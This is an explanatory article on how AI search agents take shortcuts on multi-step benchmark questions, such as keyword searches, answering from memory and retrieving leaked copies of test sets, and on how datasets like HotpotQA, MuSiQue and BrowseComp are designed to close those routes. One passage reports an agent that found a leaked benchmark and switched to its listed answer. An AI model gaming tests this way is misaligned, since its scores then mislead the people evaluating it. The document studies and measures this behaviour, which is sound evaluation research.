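# Shortcuts taken by AI search agents, and how questions are rewritten to remove them

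## Search agents, multi-step questions and what a shortcut looks like

A search agent is a language model that issues search queries, reads the results and decides when to answer. Companies sell the more elaborate ones as "deep research" products. Developers test and train search agents on questions that should take a chain of searches, with each query based on what the previous search found. Agents often reach the right answer by a shorter route, which researchers call a shortcut, such as searching for one unusual phrase in the question. A benchmark (a standard set of test questions) normally records only whether the final answer is right, so an agent that took a shortcut gets the same score as one that worked through every step.

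*FORT-Searcher* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on building questions that resist shortcuts, describes a run of this kind. The question asks for a Canadian union leader but doesn't name him, his union or his city. He held a regional post in a large North American forestry union in the later 1980s, and the union's acronym could also stand for a water association or a wrestling organization. The city takes its name from an Indigenous word for grizzly bear and is in the southern interior of Canada's westernmost province. When the provincial government announced new labor laws in the mid-1980s, he said that people there want to work, not protest. Two more clues concern temperature readings at the city's airport and a pickleball player with the same name as the union leader.

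The answer, Jack Munro, appeared in the agent's second round, after the query *IWA union leader Kelowna 1980s "want to work not protest"*. Deng and colleagues do not list the steps the question's writer intended, but the clues suggest them.

| Clue | Step a solver would expect to take | What the reported query shows |
|---|---|---|
| Forestry union with an ambiguous acronym | Identify the International Woodworkers of America (IWA) | "IWA" is already in the query |
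| City with a name from a word for grizzly bear | Identify Kelowna, British Columbia | "Kelowna" is already in the query |
| Airport readings used in a model of lake evaporation | Find the study and confirm the city | Nothing |
| Regional leader in the later 1980s | Find the union's officers for those years and compare them | Only "union leader" and "1980s" |
| Remark about the new labor laws | Find press coverage of the laws and of the union's reaction | The remark itself, almost word for word |
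| Pickleball player from Austin, Texas | Check the candidate's name against the player's | Nothing |

The agent still had to identify the union and the city, which the question only hints at. By the second round it had either looked them up or recalled them. It is unclear which, because Deng and colleagues print the query that exposed the answer but nothing from the round before it. The quoted remark let the agent skip the middle of the task. The search results named Munro directly, so the agent did not need to go through the union's officers or the coverage of the labor laws.

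### How a search agent works

An agent of this kind runs in a loop. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides each turn into reasoning, action and observation. The model first writes out what it has and what it still lacks. It then acts, usually by sending a query to a search engine, and the observation is whatever comes back. The observation is added to the text the model reads before its next turn, so the model can use a name from one set of results in its next query. When the model decides that it has enough information, its last action is to give the answer. Researchers call the whole record a trajectory. Much of the evidence about shortcuts comes from reading trajectories, since the answer alone doesn't show how the agent reached it.

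A search returns a ranked list of links with short snippets of text, and a visit opens one of the pages so that the model can read it. Sometimes a snippet already contains the answer, so the agent doesn't need to open a page. How soon this happens, and therefore how many searches a question takes, depends partly on the search engine. *BrowseComp-Plus*, by Chen, Ma and colleagues, measured the engine's effect by giving agents a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents instead of the live web. Each search returned the opening passages of five documents. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions when the engine used BM25, an older method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. With a newer engine that compares meanings, it answered 70.1% and made fewer searches.

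An agent's search loop matters a good deal. Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof (2025), in *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*, tested an open-source system that writes a single query, opens the top link and answers from that page. It got none of 60 difficult questions right. Their modified version splits the question into smaller ones and keeps searching until it has dealt with them or reaches a limit. It got six questions right (10%), and with so few correct answers the size of the gain is uncertain.

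Before the modified system searches, its language model picks out the most specific details in the question, such as names, dates, places and numbers, and writes sub-questions around them to use as search queries. Professional web researchers would do much the same, but this method also makes shortcuts easy to find, because the most specific detail in a question may lead straight to the answer.

### Questions with several steps

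A multi-hop question should require the solver to find one fact and then use it to find the next. An intermediate entity is a person, place or thing that the question does not name and the solver must find along the way. Deng and colleagues give the example of a search for an academic advisor's other students, which can begin only once the solver has the advisor's name. If the question supplies the name, the solver can skip the first hop. In the Munro question, the union and the city are both intermediate entities.

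Many studies of shortcuts use BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions that OpenAI published in 2025. Its questions have short answers that are hard to find and easy to check. According to Allabadi and colleagues, the question writers started with the answer, which could be a person, place or thing. They then chose a set of properties that together fit nothing else and turned those properties into a question. One question asks for a short-lived 1990s television series with one actor from Tennessee, another who was a Caribbean immigrant, and a third whose father spent more than three decades in law enforcement.

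A question is much easier to write than to solve when the writer starts from the answer. Chen and colleagues analyse another BrowseComp question, which asks for the title of a research publication from before June 2023 that mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. The publication has three authors, one of whom was an assistant professor in West Bengal and another of whom holds a PhD. The answer is a work on the science of bread making. Anyone who has the title can confirm the clues in minutes from the publication and the authors' staff pages, but finding the title from the clues means searching among a very large number of assistant professors in West Bengal.

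The writers also tried to screen out questions that had an easy route to the answer. According to *LakeQA* (2026), which introduces another benchmark and reviews earlier ones, the writers ran up to five simple searches to confirm that the answer did not come up directly, and checked that leading models of the time failed on the question. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, the writer added further criteria to make the question harder.

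*BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025) followed the same design for the Chinese-language web and documented the screening more closely. Its writers tried three combinations of keywords on each of three search engines, Baidu, Bing and Google, and revised any question whose answer appeared on a first page of results. They then gave the question to two models with web search. If both found the answer consistently and with little effort, the writers made some of the conditions implicit or obscured the revealing words. Other annotators then worked on each of the resulting 480 draft questions for ten minutes with search engines alone, which led the team to discard 76 as too easy. The team dropped another 115 because more than one answer fitted the clues, leaving 289.

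These checks catch the shortcuts that a person or a 2025 model finds quickly, but a longer or luckier search may still find others. Adding criteria to an easy question gives a solver more to verify, but it also gives a search engine more to match, so a distinctive clue may make the question easier. Obscuring the revealing words, as Zhou and colleagues did, avoids this.

Scores on BrowseComp have risen steeply since its release. Allabadi and colleagues report that most systems in the original tests scored below 10% and the best scored about 50%. Deng and colleagues list the model Kimi-K3 at 91.2%. Better searching must account for some of that rise, but the scores alone can't separate its effect from that of a growing supply of shorter routes to the answers.

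### How developers train search agents

Supervised fine-tuning is one of the two main methods developers use to train search agents. They collect example trajectories, often from a stronger model, and adjust the new model until it tends to produce the same reasoning, queries and answers. Deng and colleagues used only this method to train their agent, with a large DeepSeek model as the teacher.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at each question. A program scores every attempt, commonly by comparing the final answer with the correct one, and training then makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. Chen and colleagues name Search-R1 and WebSailor as agents trained this way.

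Neither method filters out shortcuts by itself. A model trained to copy trajectories also learns any shortcuts they contain, and the reward for a correct answer is the same whether or not the agent took a shortcut.

### Three kinds of shortcut

A shortcut is a way to reach the right answer while skipping steps that the question's writer meant to require. Because this definition depends on the writer's intention, the same search can be a shortcut in a test but sensible elsewhere, such as when a historian wants the name of that union leader and finds it with one query. Shortcuts become a problem when someone treats the correct answer as evidence that the agent can carry out a long search, or uses the trajectory to teach another model how to do so. They resemble what *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls shortcut learning, in which a model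 learns a rule that works on the usual tests and fails elsewhere, such as recognizing cows by the grass around them.

The Munro case is a keyword shortcut, in which the agent searches for a distinctive word, phrase or number from the question and the results lead directly to the answer. Whether such a shortcut exists depends on how the question is worded and what the search engine can match. The formal account of shortcuts makes this precise.

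In a memory shortcut, the model already knows or guesses the answer and uses search only to confirm it. Deng and colleagues give an example that asks for the name of a famous queen. The clues begin in a coastal town where a mechanical device from the age of the telegraph still stands. The town has links with a Roman conqueror who crossed a boundary river and set off a series of wars, which ended in a naval battle that led to the queen's death. Before searching, the model proposed Cleopatra and connected the clues to Caesar and the battle of Actium. A search result showed the answer only after the model sent a query that already contained her name, and the model never needed to identify the town.

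Screening questions with search engines does little to stop a model from answering from memory. On BrowseComp-ZH, Zhou and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 answered 23.2% of the questions with no web access. With its web search on, the figure fell to 7.6%, so the search results hurt that model more than they helped. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) introduces the term "intrinsic knowledge dependence" for this reliance on memory, and reports that one model answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions without tools when a question counted as answered if any of four attempts was correct. Broad knowledge of the world can be enough for this, even if the model never saw the test questions in training.

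An agent can take keyword and memory shortcuts in the same trajectory. If the agent in the Munro case recalled "IWA" and "Kelowna" without looking them up, then two of the intermediate entities came from memory and the rest came from the quoted phrase. If an answer appears in the model's own text before any search result contains it, the model probably recalled it. But this test covers only the final answer, and a model may recall something without writing it down.

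An agent can also find a leaked copy of the test. Benchmarks circulate on the web, often with their answers, and a search for the wording of a question may bring up the question itself. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) measured how often three agents from Perplexity retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. It happened on about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written problems, and on about 1% of those in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. In one run the agent worked out an answer, saw that the dataset gave a different one, and adopted the dataset's. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by roughly 15%. The count doesn't include leaks on other sites. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, however, almost never retrieved a Hugging Face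 page.

Wang and colleagues searched more widely and distinguished degrees of leakage. A search may return only links to pages about the benchmark, a page with the question's wording or its source passage, or a page with both the question and its answer. Much of their medical material came from old examinations that preparation sites and forums copy freely. On one such set, MedMCQA, the agent they studied most closely retrieved the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions.

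BrowseComp has leaked too, though it appears to have leaked much less. Anthropic reports in the change log to its Claude Opus 4.6 system card that an improved detector flagged 11 BrowseComp answers from a multi-agent set-up as unintended solutions. The company blocked the leaked sources and reran those questions. Eight of the 11 answers were still correct, and the overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. The agents could therefore reach most of these answers without the leak, which is a reason to rerun flagged questions before counting them all as failures.

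## HotpotQA and MuSiQue: questions that were meant to need two documents

Researchers ran into shortcuts several years before language models had search tools. In the reading tests of that time, a model received a question and a set of paragraphs, and was supposed to combine at least two of the paragraphs to answer. HotpotQA, one of these tests, has 112,779 questions. Developers have since used it to train and test search agents.

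### Building questions from Wikipedia links

In *HOTPOTQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) started from the links in the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Linked articles usually have related subjects, so a question can lead from one to the other. Their example asks when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born. The solver has to learn from one article that this is Thom Yorke and then look up his date of birth in another. Yang and colleagues call Thom Yorke the bridge entity, and a question built around one is a bridge question.

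Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw two linked paragraphs and wrote a question that needed both. They also marked the sentences that supported the answer. A smaller group of questions asks for comparisons, such as whether Iron Maiden and AC/DC come from the same country. The team preferred this wording to "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?", which a solver could answer from the article on Iron Maiden alone.

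Yang and colleagues knew that some questions would need only one paragraph. They read samples from the most prolific workers, and if nearly all of a worker's sampled questions had this fault, they moved all of that worker's questions into an "easy" part of the training data. They left out of the test sets any question that their own model answered correctly with high confidence. After reading 100 of the remaining questions, they estimated that about 6% could be answered from one paragraph.

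HotpotQA has two settings. In the distractor setting, the model receives the two source paragraphs mixed with eight distractors, which are paragraphs a program picked because they share words with the question. In the full-wiki setting, the model has to find the relevant paragraphs itself among the opening paragraphs of more than five million Wikipedia articles.

### A model that reads one paragraph at a time

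Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that could not combine paragraphs, so a name found in one could not help it read another. The model used BERT, a language model from Google, to read the question with each of the ten paragraphs separately. For each paragraph, it produced a possible answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to hold no answer. It then returned the answer from the paragraph with the lowest "no answer" score.

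The single-paragraph model scored 67.08 F1 in the distractor setting. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit for words that an answer shares with the correct one. The best multi-hop model in the comparison, as of March 2019, scored 69.76. The two scores are close, although the comparison is slightly loose because the first comes from the public validation questions and the second from a hidden test set.

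One question, for example, asks for the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve was set up to protect. One paragraph connects the reserve with the bonobo, and a second gives the bonobo's former name, pygmy chimpanzee. The other eight of the ten paragraphs describe parks, islands and a French commune. Only the second paragraph is about an animal, so a model can find the former name there without knowing anything about the reserve.

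People can also answer many bridge questions without the paragraph meant to supply the first step. Min and colleagues gave 200 of these questions to graduate students in language processing. Those who saw all ten paragraphs scored 87.37 F1, while those who saw only the nine others, without that first-step paragraph, scored 82.06. The team also cut each question down to five words, starting from the question word, and the single-paragraph model still scored 52.13. Much of its success evidently came from identifying the type of answer required.

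Min and colleagues then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand, taking the distractors into account. The examples below are paraphrased.

| Type | Share | Example | How a solver can reach the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs several hops | 27% | In which city is the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology? | The paragraphs mention several universities, so the solver must find out which was his |
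| Weak distractors | 35% | Which government position did the actress who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell* hold? | Only one actress in the ten paragraphs held a government position |
| Redundant evidence | 26% | Which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? | The company had one founder, so the solver can ignore the rest |
| Single-hop | 8% | When did Poison's album "Shut Up, Make Love" come out? | One sentence has everything |

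The remaining 4% had wrong or ambiguous answers. Better distractors could fix the questions in the second row but not those in the last two rows, which make up 34% of the sample, far more than the 6% that Yang and colleagues estimated. Their sample included comparison questions, which are harder to answer from one paragraph, but this explains only a small part of the gap. The two teams must have used different standards for what a question requires.

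### Matching words in the question

Another shortcut in HotpotQA is much like the keyword shortcuts of search agents. One question, discussed in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (Jiang and Bansal, 2019), asks what the father of the goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel was voted by the IFFHS, a football statistics organization, in 1992. The solver is meant to identify the father, Peter Schmeichel, and then find the award. But a model can find the answer, World's Best Goalkeeper, by looking for a sentence with "voted", "IFFHS" and "in 1992", because no other paragraph mentions such a vote. The crowd workers could not have prevented this, because they never saw the distractors. Jiang and Bansal read 50 bridge questions and found a shortcut of this kind in 26.

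To test whether models used these shortcuts, they added paragraphs with false answers. They copied the paragraph containing the answer, then replaced the answer with a similar word (such as "Defender" for "Goalkeeper") and changed the name that connected the paragraph to the first step. The copy still matched the keywords but was about somebody or something else, so the original answer remained the only correct one. A model that carried out both steps should have been unaffected, but a strong model's share of exactly correct answers fell from 42.32% to 26.67%. When it switched from a right answer to a wrong one, the new answer overlapped a false paragraph 96.3% of the time.

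Training on such paragraphs brought the model back to 37.65%. It may have learned to follow the steps, or to recognize the false paragraphs in some new way. An experiment by Min and colleagues makes the second explanation hard to dismiss. When they chose distractors that their single-paragraph model was likely to mistake for the right paragraph, its score fell from 67.08 to 46.84. Retraining it on distractors chosen in the same way raised the score to 60.10. That model cannot combine paragraphs, so it must have found other clues. A higher score after this kind of training is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to take several steps.

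Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering*, counted keyword shortcuts with a program. It takes the five words on each side of the answer in the paragraph, removes common words such as "the" and "of", and counts how many of the remaining words also occur in the question. A question has a word-overlap shortcut if at least two words match and the matches make up at least 65% of the remaining words. If six words remain, for example, at least four must match. The team set these thresholds using 40 examples they had labelled by hand.

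By this rule, 151 of 715 bridge questions (21%) in a small subset of HotpotQA had the shortcut, as did 56 of 5,791 (about 1%) in 2WikiMultihopQA, a later dataset generated from templates and a database of facts. The HotpotQA figure is well below the 26 of 50 (52%) that Jiang and Bansal found by reading. A program that checks for identical words close to the answer will miss paraphrases and matches farther away, and the samples also differ.

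A low count doesn't mean a dataset is free of shortcuts, since word overlap is only one kind. Jiang and Bansal recommend the Corliss Archer question as a better design than the Schmeichel question, because "what government position" gives a model few words to match. But Min and colleagues list the same question as one that a solver can answer in a single step, because only one actress in the paragraphs fits. The vague wording removed the keyword shortcut, but the solver could still go by the type of answer.

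### From possible shortcuts to actual ones

These studies showed that a model could score well without combining facts, but they did not measure how much the leading models relied on this. In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) introduced a test that can be applied to any model. For a question with two supporting facts, they run the model twice, removing a different fact each time, and keep its more confident answer. If that answer is correct, the model could reach it without seeing both facts together. They call this disconnected reasoning.

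One example question asks for the country that gained independence in the year the Cold War began. If only one paragraph mentions a country's independence and its date, a model can answer "India" without knowing when the Cold War started. On HotpotQA, XLNet, a large language model of the time, scored 71.9 F1, and disconnected reasoning could account for all but 17.5 points. A much simpler model had roughly the same number of points left over, so XLNet had made almost no progress on the part of the score that required connecting facts. XLNet may still have connected facts on some questions where it didn't need to, which this test doesn't measure.

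### MuSiQue: composing questions whose steps depend on each other

The same group then tried to build a dataset without the problem, *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021). HotpotQA's workers had written complete questions and hoped that they needed two steps. The MuSiQue team instead started with single-step questions and joined them only after testing that the later one depended on the earlier one.

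MuSiQue explains its aim with a calculation. Suppose a model answers each step correctly with probability *p*, and the steps are independent. It then gets all *k* steps right with probability *p*ᵏ. Suppose it can also skip the earlier steps and still answer the last one correctly with probability *r*, which doesn't depend on the number of steps. With *p* = 0.9 and four steps, doing every step succeeds about 66% of the time, so skipping works better whenever *r* is above about 0.66. The dataset should keep *r* below *p*ᵏ, so that a model does better by completing all the steps.

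The construction went as follows:

1. The team collected single-step questions, each with its answer and source paragraph, from five datasets based on Wikipedia. They discarded any question that none of five trained models could answer even in part, since it was probably faulty.
2. They looked for pairs in which the second question mentions the answer to the first. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" has the answer Sam Nujoma, which leads to "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?"
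3. They tested whether the second question depended on the first by deleting the connecting name, which leaves "Who succeeded ___?" Trained models then tried to answer it from the correct paragraph and nine distractors. The team rejected the pair if the models did too well. They also rejected it if models could answer the first question without any paragraph, which would suggest that they knew or guessed the answer.
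4. They linked the surviving pairs into questions with two, three or four steps.
5. They divided the questions between training and testing so that the two parts had no single-step question, answer to such a question or supporting paragraph in common.
6. They gave each question 20 paragraphs. The distractors came from paragraphs that support other questions in the collection, so a model could not spot the useful ones by their general character.
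7. Crowd workers turned each set of steps into one natural question, such as "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

Only 26.5% of the second questions passed the test in step 3, so in most candidate pairs a model could find the final answer without the name that was supposed to lead to it. The finished dataset has 24,814 questions.

Trivedi and colleagues compared it with the two earlier datasets, using 20,000 training questions from each. All figures are F1 scores for the answer.

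| Who or what answers | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Model that answers from one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Model that sees the paragraphs but not the question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Model that sees the question but no paragraphs | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| Best score through disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

The single-paragraph model's score drops by about half on MuSiQue, while people's scores drop by only a few points. The table also shows that a model that never saw the questions scored 50.1 on 2WikiMultihopQA, so the dataset's low word overlap was weak evidence that it lacked shortcuts.

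The team left out some steps to see which mattered. Without the dependence test, the single-paragraph model scored 59.2 instead of 32.0, although the questions in that version were machine-written, which may have affected the result. Drawing distractors from all of Wikipedia raised its score to 41.7. Dividing the questions between training and testing at random had the largest effect, raising the score to 85.1. Facts were then repeated across the two sets, so a model could remember answers from training, an early form of the memory shortcut.

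MuSiQue is harder for every model, so not all of the improvement comes from closing shortcuts. The best multi-hop model scored 49.8 on it, and a model that never combines paragraphs still reached nearly two-thirds of that score, compared with about three-quarters of the best score on 2WikiMultihopQA. Some models also seem to have kept skipping steps. A model that explicitly worked through each step scored 57.9 on two-step questions, 47.9 on three-step questions and 28.1 on four-step questions, as the calculation above would predict. A model that read everything at once scored about 42 regardless of the number of steps.

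Researchers still use these datasets, and some overstate how strict MuSiQue is. *ARBOR* (2026), a paper on training search agents, presents it as a benchmark in which every step is necessary. When Trivedi and colleagues repeated the dependence test on their finished validation questions, using models trained on the new data, 79.0% of the later steps would have passed. This was three times the original pass rate, but a model could still answer about a fifth of those steps without the one before.

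### What open search changes

All of these repairs concern a fixed set of paragraphs. A model that has to search a large collection no longer benefits from weak distractors. Min and colleagues point out that Wikipedia has numerous actresses who held government positions, so a solver would have to find out who played Corliss Archer. The redundant and single-hop questions remain as easy in principle, because their shortcuts never depended on the distractors.

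Early scores in HotpotQA's full-wiki setting seem to support this, but they need careful reading. The F1 score of Yang and colleagues' original model fell from 59.09 to 30.42 on bridge questions, but only from 55.05 to 50.70 on comparison questions. Comparison questions usually name both articles, while a bridge question leaves out the bridge entity, so a program that searches once with the question's words may never find the second article.

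Min and colleagues' single-paragraph model scored 67.08 with the usual ten paragraphs but 39.12 with 500 retrieved ones. Adding the two source paragraphs to the 500 raised the score to 53.12, so about half of the loss came from the larger number of distractors and half from failing to retrieve the right text. A search agent can recover much of the loss from failed retrieval by searching again. Once it has read that the reserve protects bonobos, it can search for "bonobo". An agent can even get the order of such searches from the wording of HotpotQA questions, which the later benchmark WebDetective avoids.

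Distinctive phrases become more useful with open search. In the reading test, the model is given ten paragraphs, and a phrase like "voted by the IFFHS in 1992" only helps it choose among them. A search engine can use the same phrase to pick one page out of millions. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026), for example, tests an agent on HotpotQA and MuSiQue by letting it search five million Wikipedia paragraphs with the word-matching method BM25. The agent could search for the award directly, without first finding out who the goalkeeper's father is.

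The open web also has pages that combine the steps. Jiang and Bansal found no HotpotQA distractor that contained the whole chain, because a Wikipedia article on one subject rarely gives details about another. A newspaper profile of Kasper Schmeichel, however, might well mention his father's award. MuSiQue's dependence test doesn't cover this case either, because it checked each later step, with the connecting name removed, against ten paragraphs and never gave the full question to a search engine.

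## When a many-step question has a one-search answer

An unusual phrase, a name the model already knows, or a page that combines several steps can let an agent skip intermediate searches on the open web. Deng and colleagues cover these cases in a formal account of what makes a search question easy to answer. Other dataset builders had tried to make questions harder by planning longer chains or denser networks of facts. But an agent can take any route that the question's wording and the search engine allow, and the easiest one may be much shorter than the one the writer planned.

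### Clues that are enough to identify the answer

In an invented example, a question asks for the person who sat on the first committee of the Orrin Valley Choral Society, went on a plant-collecting expedition that the society's founder led, and later had a primary school in Orrin County named after them. Four people nearly fit this description.

| Person | First committee | Expedition | School |
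|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Brenn | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ruth Colby | Yes | Yes | No |
| Jonas Dace | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mina Esk | No | Yes | Yes |

Only Ada Brenn fits all three clues. Any two of them leave two candidates, so a solver needs all three.

An identifying subset is a set of clues from the question that singles out the answer. A question has a set of candidates *X* and a set of clues *C*, and each clue is a test that a candidate passes or fails. For any subset *P* of *C*, Ans(*P*) is the set of candidates that pass every test in *P*. *P* is identifying if Ans(*P*) = {*y*}, where *y* is the correct answer. In the invented question, only the full set of three clues is identifying.

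Whether a subset is identifying depends on the facts, not on what the writer intended. A writer may add ten clues without noticing that one of them fits only the answer. The framework assumes that all the clues together fit a single answer, or Ans(*C*) = {*y*}. Real questions don't always meet this condition, which is why the BrowseComp-ZH team dropped 115 of its draft questions.

### Which searches a solver can make, and when

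The solver also needs a way to check the clues. A query *θ* is executable if the solver already has every name, date or phrase the query requires, from the question or from earlier search results. In symbols, this is Const(*θ*) ⊆ *K*, where Const(*θ*) is the set of terms *θ* requires and *K* is everything the solver has so far.

Suppose each clue in the example is on its own page and a search returns one page at a time. The society's history lists the first committee and names the founder, Edda Marl. The expedition's member list comes up only in a search for Marl's name. The county has a page on the people its schools are named after. The solver can search for the society or the schools immediately, but it can't search for the expedition until it has read the society's history.

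Two numbers describe how much work it takes to check a set of clues:

- Evidence dispersion, *M*(*P*), is the smallest number of searches that could return evidence for every clue in *P* if the solver could send any query from the start. In the example it is 3, because the evidence is on three pages.
- Dependency depth, dep(*P*), is the length of the longest chain of searches in which each needs something that the previous one found. If there are several possible routes, the definition takes the one whose longest chain is shortest. In the example it is 2, because the expedition search needs the founder's name from the society's history and the school search needs nothing.

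### The lower bound on search cost

Deng and colleagues define cost in terms of an idealized solver that can read and combine what it retrieves but has no prior knowledge about the question. The solver sends only executable queries. It answers only after the evidence confirms that its candidate passes every test in an identifying subset, but it does not have to show that the other candidates fail.

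Let *Q*(*P*) be the smallest number of searches with which such a solver can confirm the clues in *P*. Let *D* be the expected number of searches in a successful run, using the solver for which this number is lowest. Then, in slightly simplified notation:

*D* ≥ min *Q*(*P*) ≥ min max{*M*(*P*), dep(*P*)}

Each minimum covers all the identifying subsets of the question.

The first inequality holds because every successful run is one of the routes that *Q* covers. Each such run ends with an identifying subset confirmed and contains only executable queries. So neither a single successful run nor an average over many can be shorter than the shortest of those routes.

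The second inequality holds because a route needs at least *M*(*P*) searches to collect the evidence and must include the chain of at least dep(*P*) dependent searches. The same search can count toward both, so the bound uses the larger number rather than their sum.

For the invented question, the bound is 3, the larger of 3 and 2. Three searches are also enough: one for the society, one for Marl's expedition and one for the schools. But some questions need more searches than the bound. Suppose the founder's name were on a fourth page that confirmed none of the clues. The evidence would still be on three pages and the longest chain would still have two links, so the bound would stay at 3, but the solver would need a fourth search to find the name.

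### How one clue can make the others unnecessary

If the question also says that the person once told a newspaper, "I would sooner count mosses than money," the shortest route becomes a single search. An article prints the remark and names Ada Brenn as the speaker, and nobody else has ever said it. The remark is therefore an identifying subset by itself, and the solver can search for it immediately.

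Everything that made the question look difficult is still there, including the expedition that nobody can look up without the founder's name. But the solver can ignore it, because the minimum in the bound covers every identifying subset, planned or not. Deng and colleagues state the general result as a corollary. If a solver can send a query at the start that returns evidence confirming an identifying subset, the cheapest route has one search, however large or deep the planned structure is. (The only exception is a question that needs no search at all.)

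Suppose the writer then weakens the clue, so that the question mentions only a person who told a newspaper that they cared little for money. If all four people in the table have said something similar, the clue no longer distinguishes them. The solver again needs the three original clues, and therefore three searches.

| Version of the question | Smallest identifying subset | Evidence dispersion | Dependency depth | Searches on the cheapest route |
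|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three clues | All three | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Three clues, with the founder's name on a fourth page | All three | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Three clues and the exact quotation | The quotation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three clues and the weakened quotation | The three original clues | 3 | 2 | 3 |

### A cheap route may go unused

The one-search result shows that a shortcut exists, but an agent may not find it. An agent given the version with the exact quotation could start with the choral society and work through all the other clues before searching for the remark.

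*D* is lenient in a similar way, because it covers only successful runs, even if the solver rarely succeeds. For example, a solver might pick one of a thousand possible queries at random and give up if the result doesn't settle the question. If only one of those queries works, every successful run takes one search, although the solver fails 999 times out of 1,000. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that *D* need not reflect the effort of finding a route reliably.

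A high minimum would be more informative, because every successful run of the idealized solver would have to search a lot. But nobody can calculate the minimum for the live web, since that would require listing every candidate, every identifying subset and every route through the search engine. A dataset builder can show that a question takes little searching by finding one short route, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the question is hard.

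The number of searches a question needs also depends on the search tool, which the framework treats as part of the question. In the invented example, a tool that returns several documents at once, like the one in BrowseComp-Plus, might save a search by finding the society's history and the page on school names together.

### Four ways to make a question cheaper

Deng and colleagues use the framework to identify four risks that a question writer can try to control. One is that a single page covers several clues, which they call evidence co-coverage. In the invented example, a local newspaper might have published a profile of Ada Brenn that mentions the committee, the expedition and the school. The profile would reduce evidence dispersion from 3 to 1 without making any clue more distinctive. If a search for the choral society brings up the profile, one search is enough. A writer creates this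 risk by taking every clue from the same biography.

A clue can also be too distinctive, a risk Deng and colleagues call single-clue selectivity. They contrast two facts about Marie Curie. Many people have worked at a university in France, but only she has won Nobel Prizes in two different sciences, so a question that includes the second fact hardly needs any other clues.

A few clues together can have the same effect even when each looks harmless. Deng and colleagues give a draft question that asks for the director of a film. The film's plot involves business schemes and a growing scam, its composer plays a keyboard instrument, and its running time in minutes is a three-digit number whose digits add up to 10. In the year it was released, the Soviet Union shot down a target that had set out from a place with four runways. Ten running times below 200 minutes fit the clue about digits, so that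 clue excludes fairly little by itself. But the Soviet Union and the four runways together point to one Cold War incident, which gives the year. According to Deng and colleagues, the running time then narrows the films to one, so the solver can skip the clue about the composer.

"Soviet Union" and the number of runways also illustrate the risk of exposed constants, which are searchable terms in a question's wording. They let a solver begin with a search that the writer expected to come later. This saves a search only if the solver doesn't need the skipped one for something else. If the invented question named Edda Marl, the solver could look up the expedition immediately, and dependency depth would fall from 2 to 1. The solver would still need the society's history to check the committee, so the first version of the example would take as many searches as before. The version with the founder's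 name on a fourth page would take one fewer, because that page has no other use.

These risks overlap. An exact quotation like the one in the Jack Munro question is both easy to search for and true of only one person.

Answering from memory, which Deng and colleagues call prior-knowledge binding, is different because it doesn't change the shortest route for the idealized solver, which has no memory. In the Cleopatra example, the model put her name in a query before the question or any search result had supplied it, so the idealized solver could not have sent that query. A solver that had never heard of her might still have needed a long search. This risk therefore depends on the model as well as the question, and a question that is safe with one model may not be safe with a larger one.

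### Measuring shortcuts in finished searches

Nobody can calculate which route to the answer takes the least effort for a real question, so Deng and colleagues use three measures to look for signs of shortcuts in the trajectories of agents that answered correctly.

The solving cost of a trajectory *τ*, written Ω(*τ*) = |*τ*|, is the number of search calls it contains. Three queries sent in one round count as three calls.

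Answer hit time is the round in which the correct answer first appears in either the search results or the model's visible text. In symbols, *T*(hit) = min{*T*(tool), *T*(model)}, where *T*(tool) and *T*(model) are the rounds of its first appearance in each. Other recognized forms of the answer also count. Anything the model writes before its first search belongs to round 0.

The answer-before-evidence indicator is 1 if the model names the answer before any search result shows it or without any result ever showing it, and 0 otherwise. The answer-before-evidence rate is the average of this indicator over the successful trajectories.

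An early hit can occur without a shortcut. In the invented example, an agent that begins with the society's history sees Ada Brenn's name on the committee list, so the hit time is 1. But the agent has no reason yet to prefer her to the other members, and it still has two searches to make. Deng and colleagues note that hit time marks when the answer first appears, not when the agent has enough evidence for it. They do report that later hit times tend to go with more demanding chains of dependent searches.

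Human annotators also checked the answer-before-evidence indicator on 100 trajectories it had flagged and 100 it had not. They found that the model had proposed the answer before finding the evidence in 89% of the flagged trajectories and 3% of the others.

These errors make low measured rates of such behavior less reliable than high ones. If the indicator flags 20% of a dataset's trajectories and the same error rates apply, the true share is also about 20%, because the false alarms and missed cases nearly cancel out. If it flags only 2%, the true share would be closer to 5%, and the indicator would have missed most of the cases.

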